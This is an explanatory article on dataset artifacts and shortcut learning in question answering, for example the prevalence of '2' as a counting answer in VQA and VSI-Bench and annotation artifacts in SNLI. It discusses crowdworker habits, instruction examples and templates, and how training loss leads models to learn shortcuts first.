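# Dataset artifacts and shortcut answers in question answering

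## What a dataset artifact is, and why "2" is so often right

In question answering, a computer program receives a question, usually with something to consult, such as a photograph, a video or a passage of text, and returns an answer. Researchers measure progress with datasets of questions whose correct answers they already know. Readers then take a program's score as a measure of some skill, such as reading or counting. They can be wrong, because many of these datasets contain regularities that let a program answer correctly without the skill.

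Counting questions are the standard example. VQA, short for Visual Question Answering, was the first large dataset of questions about photographs. It has 204,721 photographs and 614,163 questions, all written by paid crowdworkers and each answered by ten other people (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, *VQA*, 2015, extended 2016). *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the questions that begin "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those that begin "What sport is". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the tennis figure, and that "white" is correct for a smaller share, 23%, of questions beginning "What color are the". A program that always answers "2" to "How many" questions therefore gets about two in five right without using the image.

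Newer datasets have the same problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench in *Thinking in Space*. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes, and every counting question follows the template "How many {category}(s) are in this room?" Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that over half of the correct answers to these questions are "2". One contributing cause is that the counting questions leave out any kind of object that occurs only once in a room. This makes 2 the lowest possible answer, and most kinds of object that occur more than once probably occur only a few times.

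### Three formats and their scoring rules

How much credit a program gets for correctly guessing "2" depends on the scoring rule, which in turn depends on the question format. The simplest rule is accuracy, the share of questions the program answers correctly.

Questions about images often call for a short free answer. In VQA 89% of the answers to questions about photographs are a single word. People still disagree about them (one person's "white" is another's "tan"), so VQA compares a program's answer with all ten human answers:

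$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

An answer that three of the ten people gave earns full credit, and an answer that one person gave earns a third. Before comparing answers, the scoring script converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It also averages the score over the ten ways of leaving one person out, so an answer that exactly three people gave actually earns 0.9. A program can therefore earn nearly full marks by answering "2" for a photograph where most people counted three.

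This rule helps explain why two published figures seem to conflict. Agrawal and colleagues report that "2" makes up 26% of the answers to "number" questions about photographs, well below the 39% for "How many" questions. (The share is 40% for VQA's separate set of clip-art scenes.) Part of the gap arises because "number" questions also include questions such as what number is on a bus. But "2" makes up only 3.2% of all the human answers, while "How many" questions make up about 10.3% of all questions. Even if every "2" answered a "How many" question, it would make up only about 31% of the answers to those questions. So the 39% most likely counts questions on which "2" won the vote or earned credit, while the 26% counts individual answers. Anyone comparing answer skew across datasets has to check which of the two each paper reports.

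The second format is questions about a passage. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers wrote its questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer is a span, a run of words copied from the paragraph. SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match gives a point only if the predicted span matches a reference answer exactly, again ignoring case, punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction), on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and a program returns "the Denver Broncos team", exact match is 0. Without "the", two of the three predicted words are in the reference and both reference words are in the prediction, so precision is 2/3, recall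 is 1 and F1 is 80.

Here, the equivalent of answering "2" is picking an answer of the right type. If a question begins "When" and the passage contains only one date, a program can return that date without working out what event the question is about.

In multiple choice, the third format, the program picks from a list of options. The score is accuracy, and the baseline is chance, which is 25% with four options. VQA also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question, which always include the ten most popular answers in the dataset, "2" among them. Agrawal and colleagues added those so that a program could not infer the type of question from the options.

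VSI-Bench uses multiple choice for some tasks and numerical answers for others, including counting. It scores numerical answers with its own metric, mean relative accuracy, which compares the answer's relative error with ten limits from 50% down to 5% and gives 0.1 points for each limit the error is below. When the true count is 3, an answer of "2" has an error of one third, which is below the 50, 45, 40 and 35% limits, so it earns 0.4. When the true count is 4, the error is exactly 50% and "2" earns nothing. A program that always answers "2" gets full marks on more than half of the counting questions and 0.4 on every question whose answer is 3, so its score is higher than the share of questions whose answer is 2.

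### Artifact and shortcut

A *dataset artifact* is a pattern that comes from how people made the dataset and that can be used to predict answers without the skill the dataset is meant to test. A *shortcut* is a rule a model uses that relies on such a pattern, so it works on the dataset but fails where the pattern is absent. Anyone can find an artifact by tabulating the dataset's answers, but finding a shortcut requires experiments on the particular model that uses it.

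The regularity is usually in the relation between part of the input and the answer, and the overall mix of answers can hide it. Goyal and colleagues point out that questions starting "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those starting "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. A dataset could contain equal numbers of yeses and noes and still have both patterns, because an even distribution of answers $P(A)$ is compatible with a very uneven $P(A \mid Q)$, the distribution of answers given the question. This is why their second version of VQA balances answers question by question. A *language prior* is the tendency of the question's wording alone to predict the answer to a question about an image.

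Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances*, describe the shortcut that corresponds to the "2" artifact: once a model detects that a question begins "how many", it tends to output "2" without using the rest of the input. An artifact doesn't guarantee a shortcut, though. Agrawal and colleagues trained a simple model on VQA's questions, once without the images and once with them, and also had people answer with and without the images. Their accuracies, in percent, on two types of question were:

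| Question begins | People, no image | Model, no image | Model, with image | People, with image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How many" | 30.5 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 86.3 |
| "What sport" | 17.9 | 38.0 | 81.1 | 95.6 |

Answers to counting and sport questions are about equally skewed. Without the image, the model scores about as well as it would by always answering "2" to counting questions and "tennis" to sport questions. With the image, its sport score more than doubles, but its counting score drops slightly. This is likely because the model's image features summarized the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognize a tennis court but of little use for counting chairs. For counting, the model had nothing better to use than the wording of the question. Today's models extract far more from images, but the same comparison works on them.

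One can fairly object to calling this a defect, because if a photograph is blurry and two fifths of such questions have the answer "2", then "2" is the best guess, and a person who knew the odds would make it too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) similarly concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". The guess becomes a problem when someone reads the resulting score as a measure of counting, or relies on the model where the odds are different.

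### Why an ordinary test set misses it

Researchers usually use a held-out test set to check whether a model has merely memorized its training examples. They collect one pool of questions, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. This detects a model that only memorized, but not one that answers "2", because the same people wrote the questions in both parts, about the same sort of photographs and under the same instructions, so "2" is equally common in both.

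Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. At least three rules would have produced that result, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and no test with the same arrangement can show which one the network learned. When the researchers tested it on pictures in which location no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. An *out-of-distribution test* is a test like this second one, on data whose regularities differ from those of the training data. Collecting more test data in the old way doesn't solve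 the problem, because a larger test set only measures the same misleading quantity more precisely.

The effect also appears on a real benchmark. Brown and colleagues took LLaVA-Video-7B, an openly available video model, and trained it further on 10,000 questions that they generated with VSI-Bench's own templates from different rooms. None of these were test questions. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when it had the video and by 18.8 points when it did not. Since nearly the whole gain was available without the video, the gain by itself is very weak evidence that the model got better at interpreting what the video shows. The model may still have used the video when it had it.

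An illustrative calculation shows how much a shortcut can add. Suppose a model really counts the objects on half of the "How many" questions, always correctly, and answers "2" on the rest. If "2" is the right answer 39% of the time in both halves, the model scores

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.39 = 0.695,$$

or 69.5%. A different model that really counts on 69.5% of the questions, and gets nothing on the others, has the same score. In general, a model that counts on a share $c$ of the questions and falls back on an answer that is right with probability $p$ scores $s = c + (1-c)p$, and so $c = (s-p)/(1-p)$. That formula recovers the 50% only for someone who already knows that the model falls back on "2", and the score doesn't contain this information. Move the half-counting model to a test set where "2" is right only 10% of the time and it scores 55%, with its counting unchanged.

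The assumption about the two halves matters because models tend to count correctly in easy scenes, which may well be the ones with two objects. If "2" were the answer to 50% of the questions where the model counts correctly and 28% of those where it doesn't, the overall share would still be 39%, but the model would score 64%. The shortcut raises the score most when the usual answer is common among the questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

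A simple first precaution is to report the constant answer's score next to the model's. Yang and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench, using a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each task. Seven of the twelve open models they tested scored below their chance-level baseline. Beating such a baseline doesn't show much, since a model can do it by learning a rule only slightly finer than "always 2".

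### Biased training data and biased test data

Brown and colleagues separate two ways in which a dataset can fail. A *training failure* occurs when a biased training set produces a brittle model that doesn't work on other data. For example, a model that has learned to answer "How many" questions with "2" will miscount a shelf with fourteen boxes on it. An *evaluation failure* occurs when a model can exploit the test set, which makes its score misleading whether the model is good or bad.

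When the training and test sets come from one random split, the model learns to guess "2" from the training set, and the test set hides the problem by rewarding that guess. If only the training set is repaired, a model that stops guessing "2" loses the points it got from guessing, so it looks worse on the old test set even if it counts a little better. Repairing only the test set makes the scores more accurate but doesn't improve any existing model.

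Someone training a model on a dataset has to worry about both failures, but someone comparing general-purpose models on a published benchmark mostly has to worry about the test set, because, as Brown and colleagues note, most benchmarks for models that take images and text have no training set. Their figure for the "2"s in VSI-Bench is part of an audit of the test set, in which a text-only model learns from some of the questions and answers the rest.

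### Regularities of the dataset and knowledge of the world

A model may also answer without the image by using general knowledge. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a language model can answer tolerably well from the text about appliances in its training data. They call this a *knowledge-based* shortcut and distinguish it from *statistical* shortcuts, which come from regularities in a benchmark's own questions and answers. The run of "2"s is statistical. So is a pattern they found in CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, which general knowledge would hardly lead anyone to expect. In its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42.

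One way to distinguish world knowledge from dataset artifacts is to make the language model inside a vision system larger, so that it knows more, and test it without images. Brown and colleagues did this with three sizes of one system. Scores rose with size on MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench, so knowing more about the world helped little there. Yet a model trained on questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench can score much higher on it, even without images.

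The VQA figures in the table above allow a rougher comparison of the same kind. People who couldn't see the image had knowledge of the world but hadn't studied VQA's answers, and they got 30.5% of "How many" questions and 17.9% of "What sport" questions right. The model without the image, which had been trained on VQA's answers, got 43.8% and 38.0%. Much of the difference presumably comes from regularities the model learned from the dataset, but some of it may arise because people guess a variety of sports, while a model picks the most likely one every time.

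Some questions allow both statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts. "What color is the banana?" can be answered from general knowledge, and "yellow" is also the dominant answer in the dataset because the photographs show real bananas. A dataset's builder can break the statistical shortcut by changing the mix of answers, but the knowledge-based shortcut keeps working on any new set of ordinary refrigerators and bananas, and fails only on unusual ones. Even if every question type had an even spread of answers, a model could still answer some questions from general knowledge, without using the image.

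## Where the regularities come from: question writers, instructions and templates

Most question-answering datasets come from paid workers who follow someone else's instructions and write about a picture or passage they didn't choose. Patterns can enter at each of these steps, and the remedy depends on the step. The dataset's builder can replace a few careless workers who produce a pattern, but if the pattern comes from the examples in the instructions, the replacements will produce it too.

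### Writers who can see the picture

VQA's question writers could see the photograph, and this influenced what they asked. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a photograph without one, so when they do ask, the answer is usually "yes". Goyal and colleagues, who credit the observation to Zhang and colleagues, call this *visual priming bias*. Their most extreme example is questions that begin "Do you see a". A program that answers "yes" to all of them, without reading the rest of the question or using the photograph, scores 87%. The effect is weaker across all yes/no questions, where Zhang and colleagues report that "yes" is correct 68% of the time.

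One way to test this explanation is to hide the picture from the person asking. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, paired crowdworkers in a live chat about photographs from the COCO collection, which VQA also used. One worker saw only a one-line caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene. The other saw the photograph and answered. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA.

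The drop is in the direction that priming predicts, since people who can't see a photograph will often ask about things that aren't in it. But other things changed too, so some of the 14-point difference may have nothing to do with what the questioner saw. VQA's instructions asked writers to stump a "smart robot", while the chat's questioners were trying to build up a mental image, and answerers in the chat could reply at length or say that they couldn't tell. The caption also primes questioners. Given a caption about an elephant walking away from a pool, one began with "Is there only 1 elephant?" When Das and colleagues replaced the caption with a heavily blurred photograph, questioners asked things like "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"

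### Small counts: the world or the choice of question

Priming may also explain part of the run of "2"s. The answer counts in *VQA* for photographs are:

| Answer | Times people gave it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8,812 |
| 1 | 46,537 |
| 2 | 80,031 |
| 3 | 41,334 |
| 4 | 27,174 |
| 5 | 14,373 |
| 6 | 10,103 |

If these numbers simply reflected what is in the photographs, they should resemble a tally of the objects there. *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* (Chattopadhyay, Vedantam and colleagues, 2016) counts the objects of each of 80 categories in each COCO photograph. The most common count is 0, because most categories, such as giraffes and ovens, are absent from most photographs. The next most common is 1, and the tally leans heavily toward low numbers.

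So the contents of the photographs probably explain why "6" is a much rarer answer than "3", but they don't explain why "2" is 1.7 times as common as "1", or why "0" is so rare. Those features seem to result from what people choose to ask. People rarely ask how many there are of something that isn't in the photograph, and "How many dogs are there?" is an odd question to ask about a photograph of one dog, because the plural suggests that there are several. If the distribution would otherwise fall steadily from "0", removing most of the zeros and many of the ones leaves a peak at "2".

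This comparison is rough because some of VQA's numbers aren't counts, and its writers asked about many things outside the 80 categories, including things that come in pairs. Writers may also have preferred small groups because people can take in up to about four objects at a glance, which psychologists call subitizing, but none of these sources measured whether writers had this preference.

*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) offers some support for the explanation. It describes a dataset in which algorithms generated some of the questions. "Two" is still the most common counting answer there, but "one" is almost as common. The designers had tried to prevent any single answer from dominating a question type, so their dataset isn't a neutral sample of the world either. But it shows that designers who control the questions can flatten much of the peak without finding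 new kinds of photograph. For questions about whether an object is present, they got an exactly even split between "yes" and "no".

### Stock ways of writing to order

A required answer constrains the questions people write even more than a picture does. The clearest evidence comes from a related task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise, usually a photo caption, and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. The workers therefore knew each hypothesis's label before writing it, much as the writer of a multiple-choice question knows which options have to be wrong.

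Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that are unusually common under one label, which suggest how workers wrote the hypotheses. For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer by changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, or an exact number to "some" or "at least". Sometimes they just deleted words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For neutral hypotheses, workers added something plausible but unstated, often a purpose, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". These hypotheses are longer, with a median of nine words. Contradictions tend to contain "no", "nobody" or "nothing", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a caption. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably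 because so many of the photographs show dogs.

To find out how much these habits reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label in six of ten inference datasets.

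Even the most telling words are infrequent, so the classifier must be relying on many small writing habits, and a dataset builder would achieve little by banning a single word such as "nobody".

### Saving effort

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopt these formulas to write quickly, but this is a guess based on the finished text. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) recorded workers' behavior directly.

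The researchers had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, each with four options. They told the workers to write challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question alone or the passage alone. The workers all had long records of approved work and earned about $15 an hour, and the writing interface logged their keystrokes and time. From these logs and the questions, the researchers measured six habits, each a plausible sign of a mental shortcut that psychologists had already described, such as settling for the first acceptable result. They averaged each measure over all of a worker's questions.

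The table lists the habits. Its last two columns give accuracies, in percent, from an experiment described below. The researchers trained a model either on questions by the third of workers who showed the habit most or on the same number of questions by randomly chosen workers, then tested it on the remaining questions.

| Habit | What the researchers measured | Trained on strongest third | Trained on random workers |
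| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little time | Time spent, also relative to passage length | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Short text | Length of question and options, amount of typing | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Correct option first | Whether the first option written is the correct one | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Answer from the edges | Whether the answer matches words in the passage's first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Repeated phrasing | Word overlap among the worker's own questions | 86.9 | 86.6 |
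| Copying | Longest sequence of words shared with the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| All six combined | The main dimension along which workers differ | 83.4 | 86.9 |

To see whether these habits are related to saving mental effort, Malaviya and colleagues gave the more active workers cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. The tempting price for the lamp is $50, but the right one is $25. Among the 49 workers who took the tests, scores correlated moderately with the habits, and most strongly with the combined measure. Some of these correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several versions of the measures for time, length and copying, and kept the version of each that correlated best with the tests.

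The habits tend to occur in the same workers, which is another sign of a common cause. The researchers report that 14% of workers were in the top quarter for at least four of the six habits, compared with about 4% if the habits were independent. Some of that clustering is unavoidable (for example, a short question takes less time to type), but probably not all of it.

One of the study's main findings is that questions by workers with strong habits are easier for models that see only part of the input. Guessing gets 25%. A model without the passage got 42.4%, a model without the question 59.5%, and a model with only the passage's first and last sentences 56.0%. A classifier that mostly compared the words of each option with the passage and question got 42.3%. All four did better on questions by the workers with the strongest habits, and the advantage shrank as the researchers included workers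 with weaker ones. On 1,982 questions that other researchers had collected about passages from many sources, the result held for every habit except taking answers from the first or last sentence.

The details fit the word "effort" less well. Time and length, the study's most direct measures of effort, correlated only weakly across workers with how easy their questions were for these models. Some of the other habits, which include copying and writing the correct option first, correlated more clearly. A dataset builder who only screens out fast workers would therefore probably miss much of the problem. A conscientious person may well write the correct answer first, simply because it is already in mind.

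In the generalization tests, models trained on questions by the workers with the strongest habits scored about 3 points lower in most rows of the table. The habit of putting the correct option first made almost no difference, and repeated phrasing made none. Some of the 3-point gap may be due to harder test questions rather than worse training questions, because the two changed together. A model trained on questions by the strongest third was tested only on questions by everyone else, which the study found to be harder, while a model trained on questions by random workers was tested on a mixture.

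The researchers also read and labeled all the questions. Questions by the quarter of workers with the strongest habits were less often valid, and more often answerable by matching words or finding something the passage stated outright. Questions by the other workers more often required combining several sentences or inferring something unstated.

Malaviya and colleagues looked for conditions that trigger the habits and found none. Passage length, the density of names in the passage and the number of questions a worker had already written all had near-zero correlations with the habits (−0.09 to 0.16). No worker could write more than 32 questions, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over long periods. Everyone also got the same pay, so the study can't show whether better pay would help.

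### The style of a few prolific writers

Many datasets have no such limit. Builders often recruit a small group of good workers and let them write as much as they like. One person wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset with 84 writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether a model can learn such a person's style and use it to perform better. They used OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge by 132 writers. They trained the language model BERT in every experiment.

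Giving the model the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Models don't normally get this information, but they can infer some of it. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writer, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 is perfect) for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's most prolific writers.

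To test how well a model handles questions from new writers, Geva and colleagues held out five less prolific writers at a time, trained on everyone else, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split in all five trials. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half the trials and higher in the rest.

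To test whether the drop only meant that the new writers' questions were harder, Geva and colleagues took prolific writers who had been kept out of training, one at a time. They moved 10 to 30% of each writer's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, this shouldn't help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every writer they tried, so the model was learning something specific to the writer. This is good evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but it doesn't quite isolate style, since one person's questions may also share topics. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's size and to a more even spread of work among its writers.

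Malaviya and colleagues' results fit that explanation. In their figures, holding out randomly chosen writers for the test set lowered accuracy by less than one point in five of seven comparisons and raised it in the other two, although they describe their study as replicating the poor generalization across writers. They limited each writer to 32 questions, so nobody wrote more than 3% of the data. Capping each writer's share is an easy precaution, and so is using different writers for the training and test sets, as Geva and colleagues recommend.

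### Examples in the instructions

Limiting each writer's share of a dataset doesn't remove patterns that all the writers share, which can come from the instructions they were given. For *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. The instructions contained few examples (about eight per task on average), and those examples tended to look alike. The researchers identified the most frequent word pattern in each set of examples by hand, then searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the collected data had the pattern.

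In Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples in the workers' instructions ask for a name with some version of "What is the name", as do nearly 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In the part of MC-TACO that deals with how long events last, all three instruction examples begin with "How long", as do 87.6% of the questions.

High percentages like these don't prove that the examples caused the pattern. Some of the patterns are as broad as "What" followed by "is", "was" or a similar verb, which is how a great many English questions begin, and "How long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They also ran a small experiment. Ten graduate students wrote questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with or without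 the examples:

| Share of questions with the dominant pattern | Without examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MC-TACO, "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| Quoref, "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Ten students are a small sample, and they aren't crowdworkers trying to earn an hourly wage. But the experiment varies the suspected cause while keeping the task the same, which comparing finished datasets can't do. It also gives a rough idea of how much the task contributes by itself. More than half of the "How long" questions would probably have appeared anyway, but only about a quarter of the "What is the name" questions.

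A repeated question form narrows the range of skills that a dataset trains and tests, but it isn't necessarily a dataset artifact in the sense used here, because it may not predict the answer. "What is the name" narrows the answer to names, but the model still has to find the right one. The effect on skills is visible in DROP, a dataset about numerical reasoning over passages, where the dominant pattern is "How many" followed by field goals, yards, points and the like. A model trained only on questions with the pattern got an F1 score of 75.7 on test questions that had it and 31.8 on those that didn't. A model trained on the full dataset got 76.0 and 78.9. Over the seven datasets that Parmar and colleagues tested, smaller models trained on all the data averaged 56.4 on questions with their dataset's pattern and 52.4 on those without it, and for larger models the gap was under 2 points. The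 patterns therefore appear to inflate ordinary scores only modestly.

### Effort against instructions

Parmar and colleagues' title shifts the blame from the workers to the people who wrote their instructions, but the evidence suggests that both contribute. All of Malaviya and colleagues' workers had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why some of them copied from the passage far more than others. Parmar and colleagues' students had the same task with and without examples, and differences in diligence probably don't explain the rise from 8% to 32%, although with ten people some of it could be luck.

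The two explanations are also compatible, and SNLI suggests how they combine. Its guidelines contained one worked example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset, and purpose clauses are characteristic of neutral hypotheses. On this reading, workers settle on a formula because they want to finish quickly, and the example in the instructions helps determine which formula they use. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varied both the examples and the incentive to hurry, which none of these studies did.

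*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on datasets, attributes many artifacts to task design and overly vague instructions. Vague instructions leave workers with little to go by except the examples, which Parmar and colleagues criticize as too narrow. Asking for variety or difficulty is not enough either. Malaviya and colleagues' interface told workers to write a "natural & difficult question", and the habits still appeared. Parmar and colleagues propose showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of examples, so that workers don't all copy the same ones.

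### Templates and machine-written options

Generating questions from templates removes the habits of individual writers, but it makes any remaining regularities easier to learn. When the same sentence form recurs over hundreds of scenes with only the object's name changed, a model can memorize the usual answer for each object. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size, so in VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the average size for the category is already close to the answer. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest (a simple statistical model) on this task, and it relied almost entirely on that average.

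In the test-set audit, training the text-only model on part of the questions and answers raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use templates. On MMMU, which doesn't, its score fell by 0.7 points, or rose by 5.4 under a different scoring rule. Templates are the most likely reason for the difference, but others are possible. VSI-Bench has about six times as many questions to learn from as the part of MMMU used in the audit, and MMMU's questions draw on much more varied knowledge.

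Generating more questions from a template doesn't remove a regularity caused by a selection rule, because the rule applies to every new batch. VSI-Bench, for example, excludes objects that occur only once. But the template's builder can correct the rule once and regenerate the questions, which is much easier than changing the habits of several hundred question writers.

If a person writes the correct option in a multiple-choice dataset and a language model writes the wrong ones, anything characteristic of machine-written text marks an option as wrong. A model can learn to recognize these signs without working out what the question asks. SWAG and HellaSwag, two such datasets, were built using *adversarial filtering* to address this problem. According to Brown and colleagues, this meant using classifiers to find the machine-written options that were easy to reject, and replacing them. A wrong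 option that gets past one classifier may still be easy for a stronger one to detect.

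## Why models learn the shortcut first

Models trained on a dataset in which "2" is the most common count tend to learn early on to answer "2", and then improve slowly. They would be right far more often if they counted the objects in the photographs, which are part of their input. They learn the shortcut first partly because of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and partly because the shortcut is much easier to compute.

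### What a skewed set of answers does to the loss

Most question-answering models assign a probability to each possible answer. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*. For a single question it is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model uses nothing but the question's type $t$, such as "How many". Let $p(a \mid t)$ be the share of questions of that type whose correct answer is $a$, and $q(a \mid t)$ the probability the model gives to $a$. Its average loss is

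$$L = -\sum_a p(a \mid t)\,\ln q(a \mid t) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, the entropy, depends only on how varied the answers are, so the model can't change it. The second measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true answer frequencies, and is zero only when they are equal. A model that sees only the question type therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the answer frequencies for that type.

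For an invented set of counting questions in which "2" has the same 39% share as in VQA, three such models compare as follows:

| | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of correct answers | 23% | 39% | 20% | 13% | 5% | |
| Model with equal probabilities | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| Model that reproduces the shares | 23% | 39% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 1.44 |
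| Model nearly certain of "2" | 1% | 96% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.83 |

Training doesn't push the model toward near-certainty about "2", because that gives the worst loss of the three. The model always answers "2" when it has to give a single answer and returns the most probable one. "2" then makes up 100% of the model's output, although it accounts for only 39% of the answers in the data. The model has to use the photograph to get the loss below 1.44.

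### How a cue that is usually right slows learning

A case with only two possible answers per question makes the next step easier to calculate. Suppose some cue points to the correct answer 90% of the time. A model that relies entirely on the cue minimizes its loss by giving the cue's answer a probability of 90%:

| | Share of questions | Loss on each | Contribution to average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
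| Cue is right | 90% | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Cue is wrong | 10% | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The average loss is 0.325, down from 0.693 for a model that assigns each answer a probability of 50%. About 71% of the remaining loss comes from the 10% of questions where the cue is wrong.

Training changes a parameter in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss falls as the parameter changes. If a parameter controls how much the model uses the intended skill, and the skill always gives the correct answer, each question contributes a gradient equal to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At the start of training, this is 0.5 for every question. Once the model follows a cue that is right 90% of the time, the gradient is 0.1 on the questions where the cue is right and 0.9 on the rest, which averages to 0.18. For a cue that is right with probability $p$, the average is $2p(1-p)$,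 so it is only 0.02 when the cue is right 99% of the time. Learning the skill therefore becomes much slower but doesn't stop. The model can also reduce the remaining loss by memorizing the exceptions, which doesn't help with new questions.

This explains why learning slows after the model has the shortcut, but not why the model learns the shortcut first. At the start, the gradient toward using the cue is $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4$, because the questions on which the cue is wrong push the other way. The gradient toward the skill is 0.5, so if both were equally easy to use, the model would learn the skill at least as fast. But to use the cue, the model only has to recognize "How many" at the start of a question, while to count, it has to find the objects, tell them apart and tally them. The order of learning depends on this difference in difficulty, which researchers have tried to measure.

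### Measuring the difference in difficulty

Ordinary datasets don't label which questions a shortcut can answer. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two datasets from SQuAD that do. Every item has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognize a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by machine-translating sentences from English to German to Chinese and back.

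In the first dataset, the shortcut is to pick the only answer of the right type. One question asks when Luther graduated. The challenging version of the passage gives both 1501, when he entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree. The shortcut version drops the sentence with 1501, so any model that looks for a date finds the answer. In the second dataset, the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The shortcut passage contains both that sentence and a paraphrase of it, while the challenging passage contains only the paraphrase. The researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found the labels mostly right. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions, and 30 of the 36 answerable challenging questions needed the paraphrase.

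To compare difficulty, Lai and colleagues trained BERT on the shortcut and challenging versions separately. In the first dataset, BERT reached an F1 score of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging one. They also tested how much of the model each version needed by blocking some of the units in BERT's last layer. The shortcut version needed only 96 unblocked units for an F1 score of 91, while the challenging version needed 384. The second dataset showed the same pattern. Blocking units in the last layer only roughly approximates using a smaller model, since the earlier layers keep their full size.

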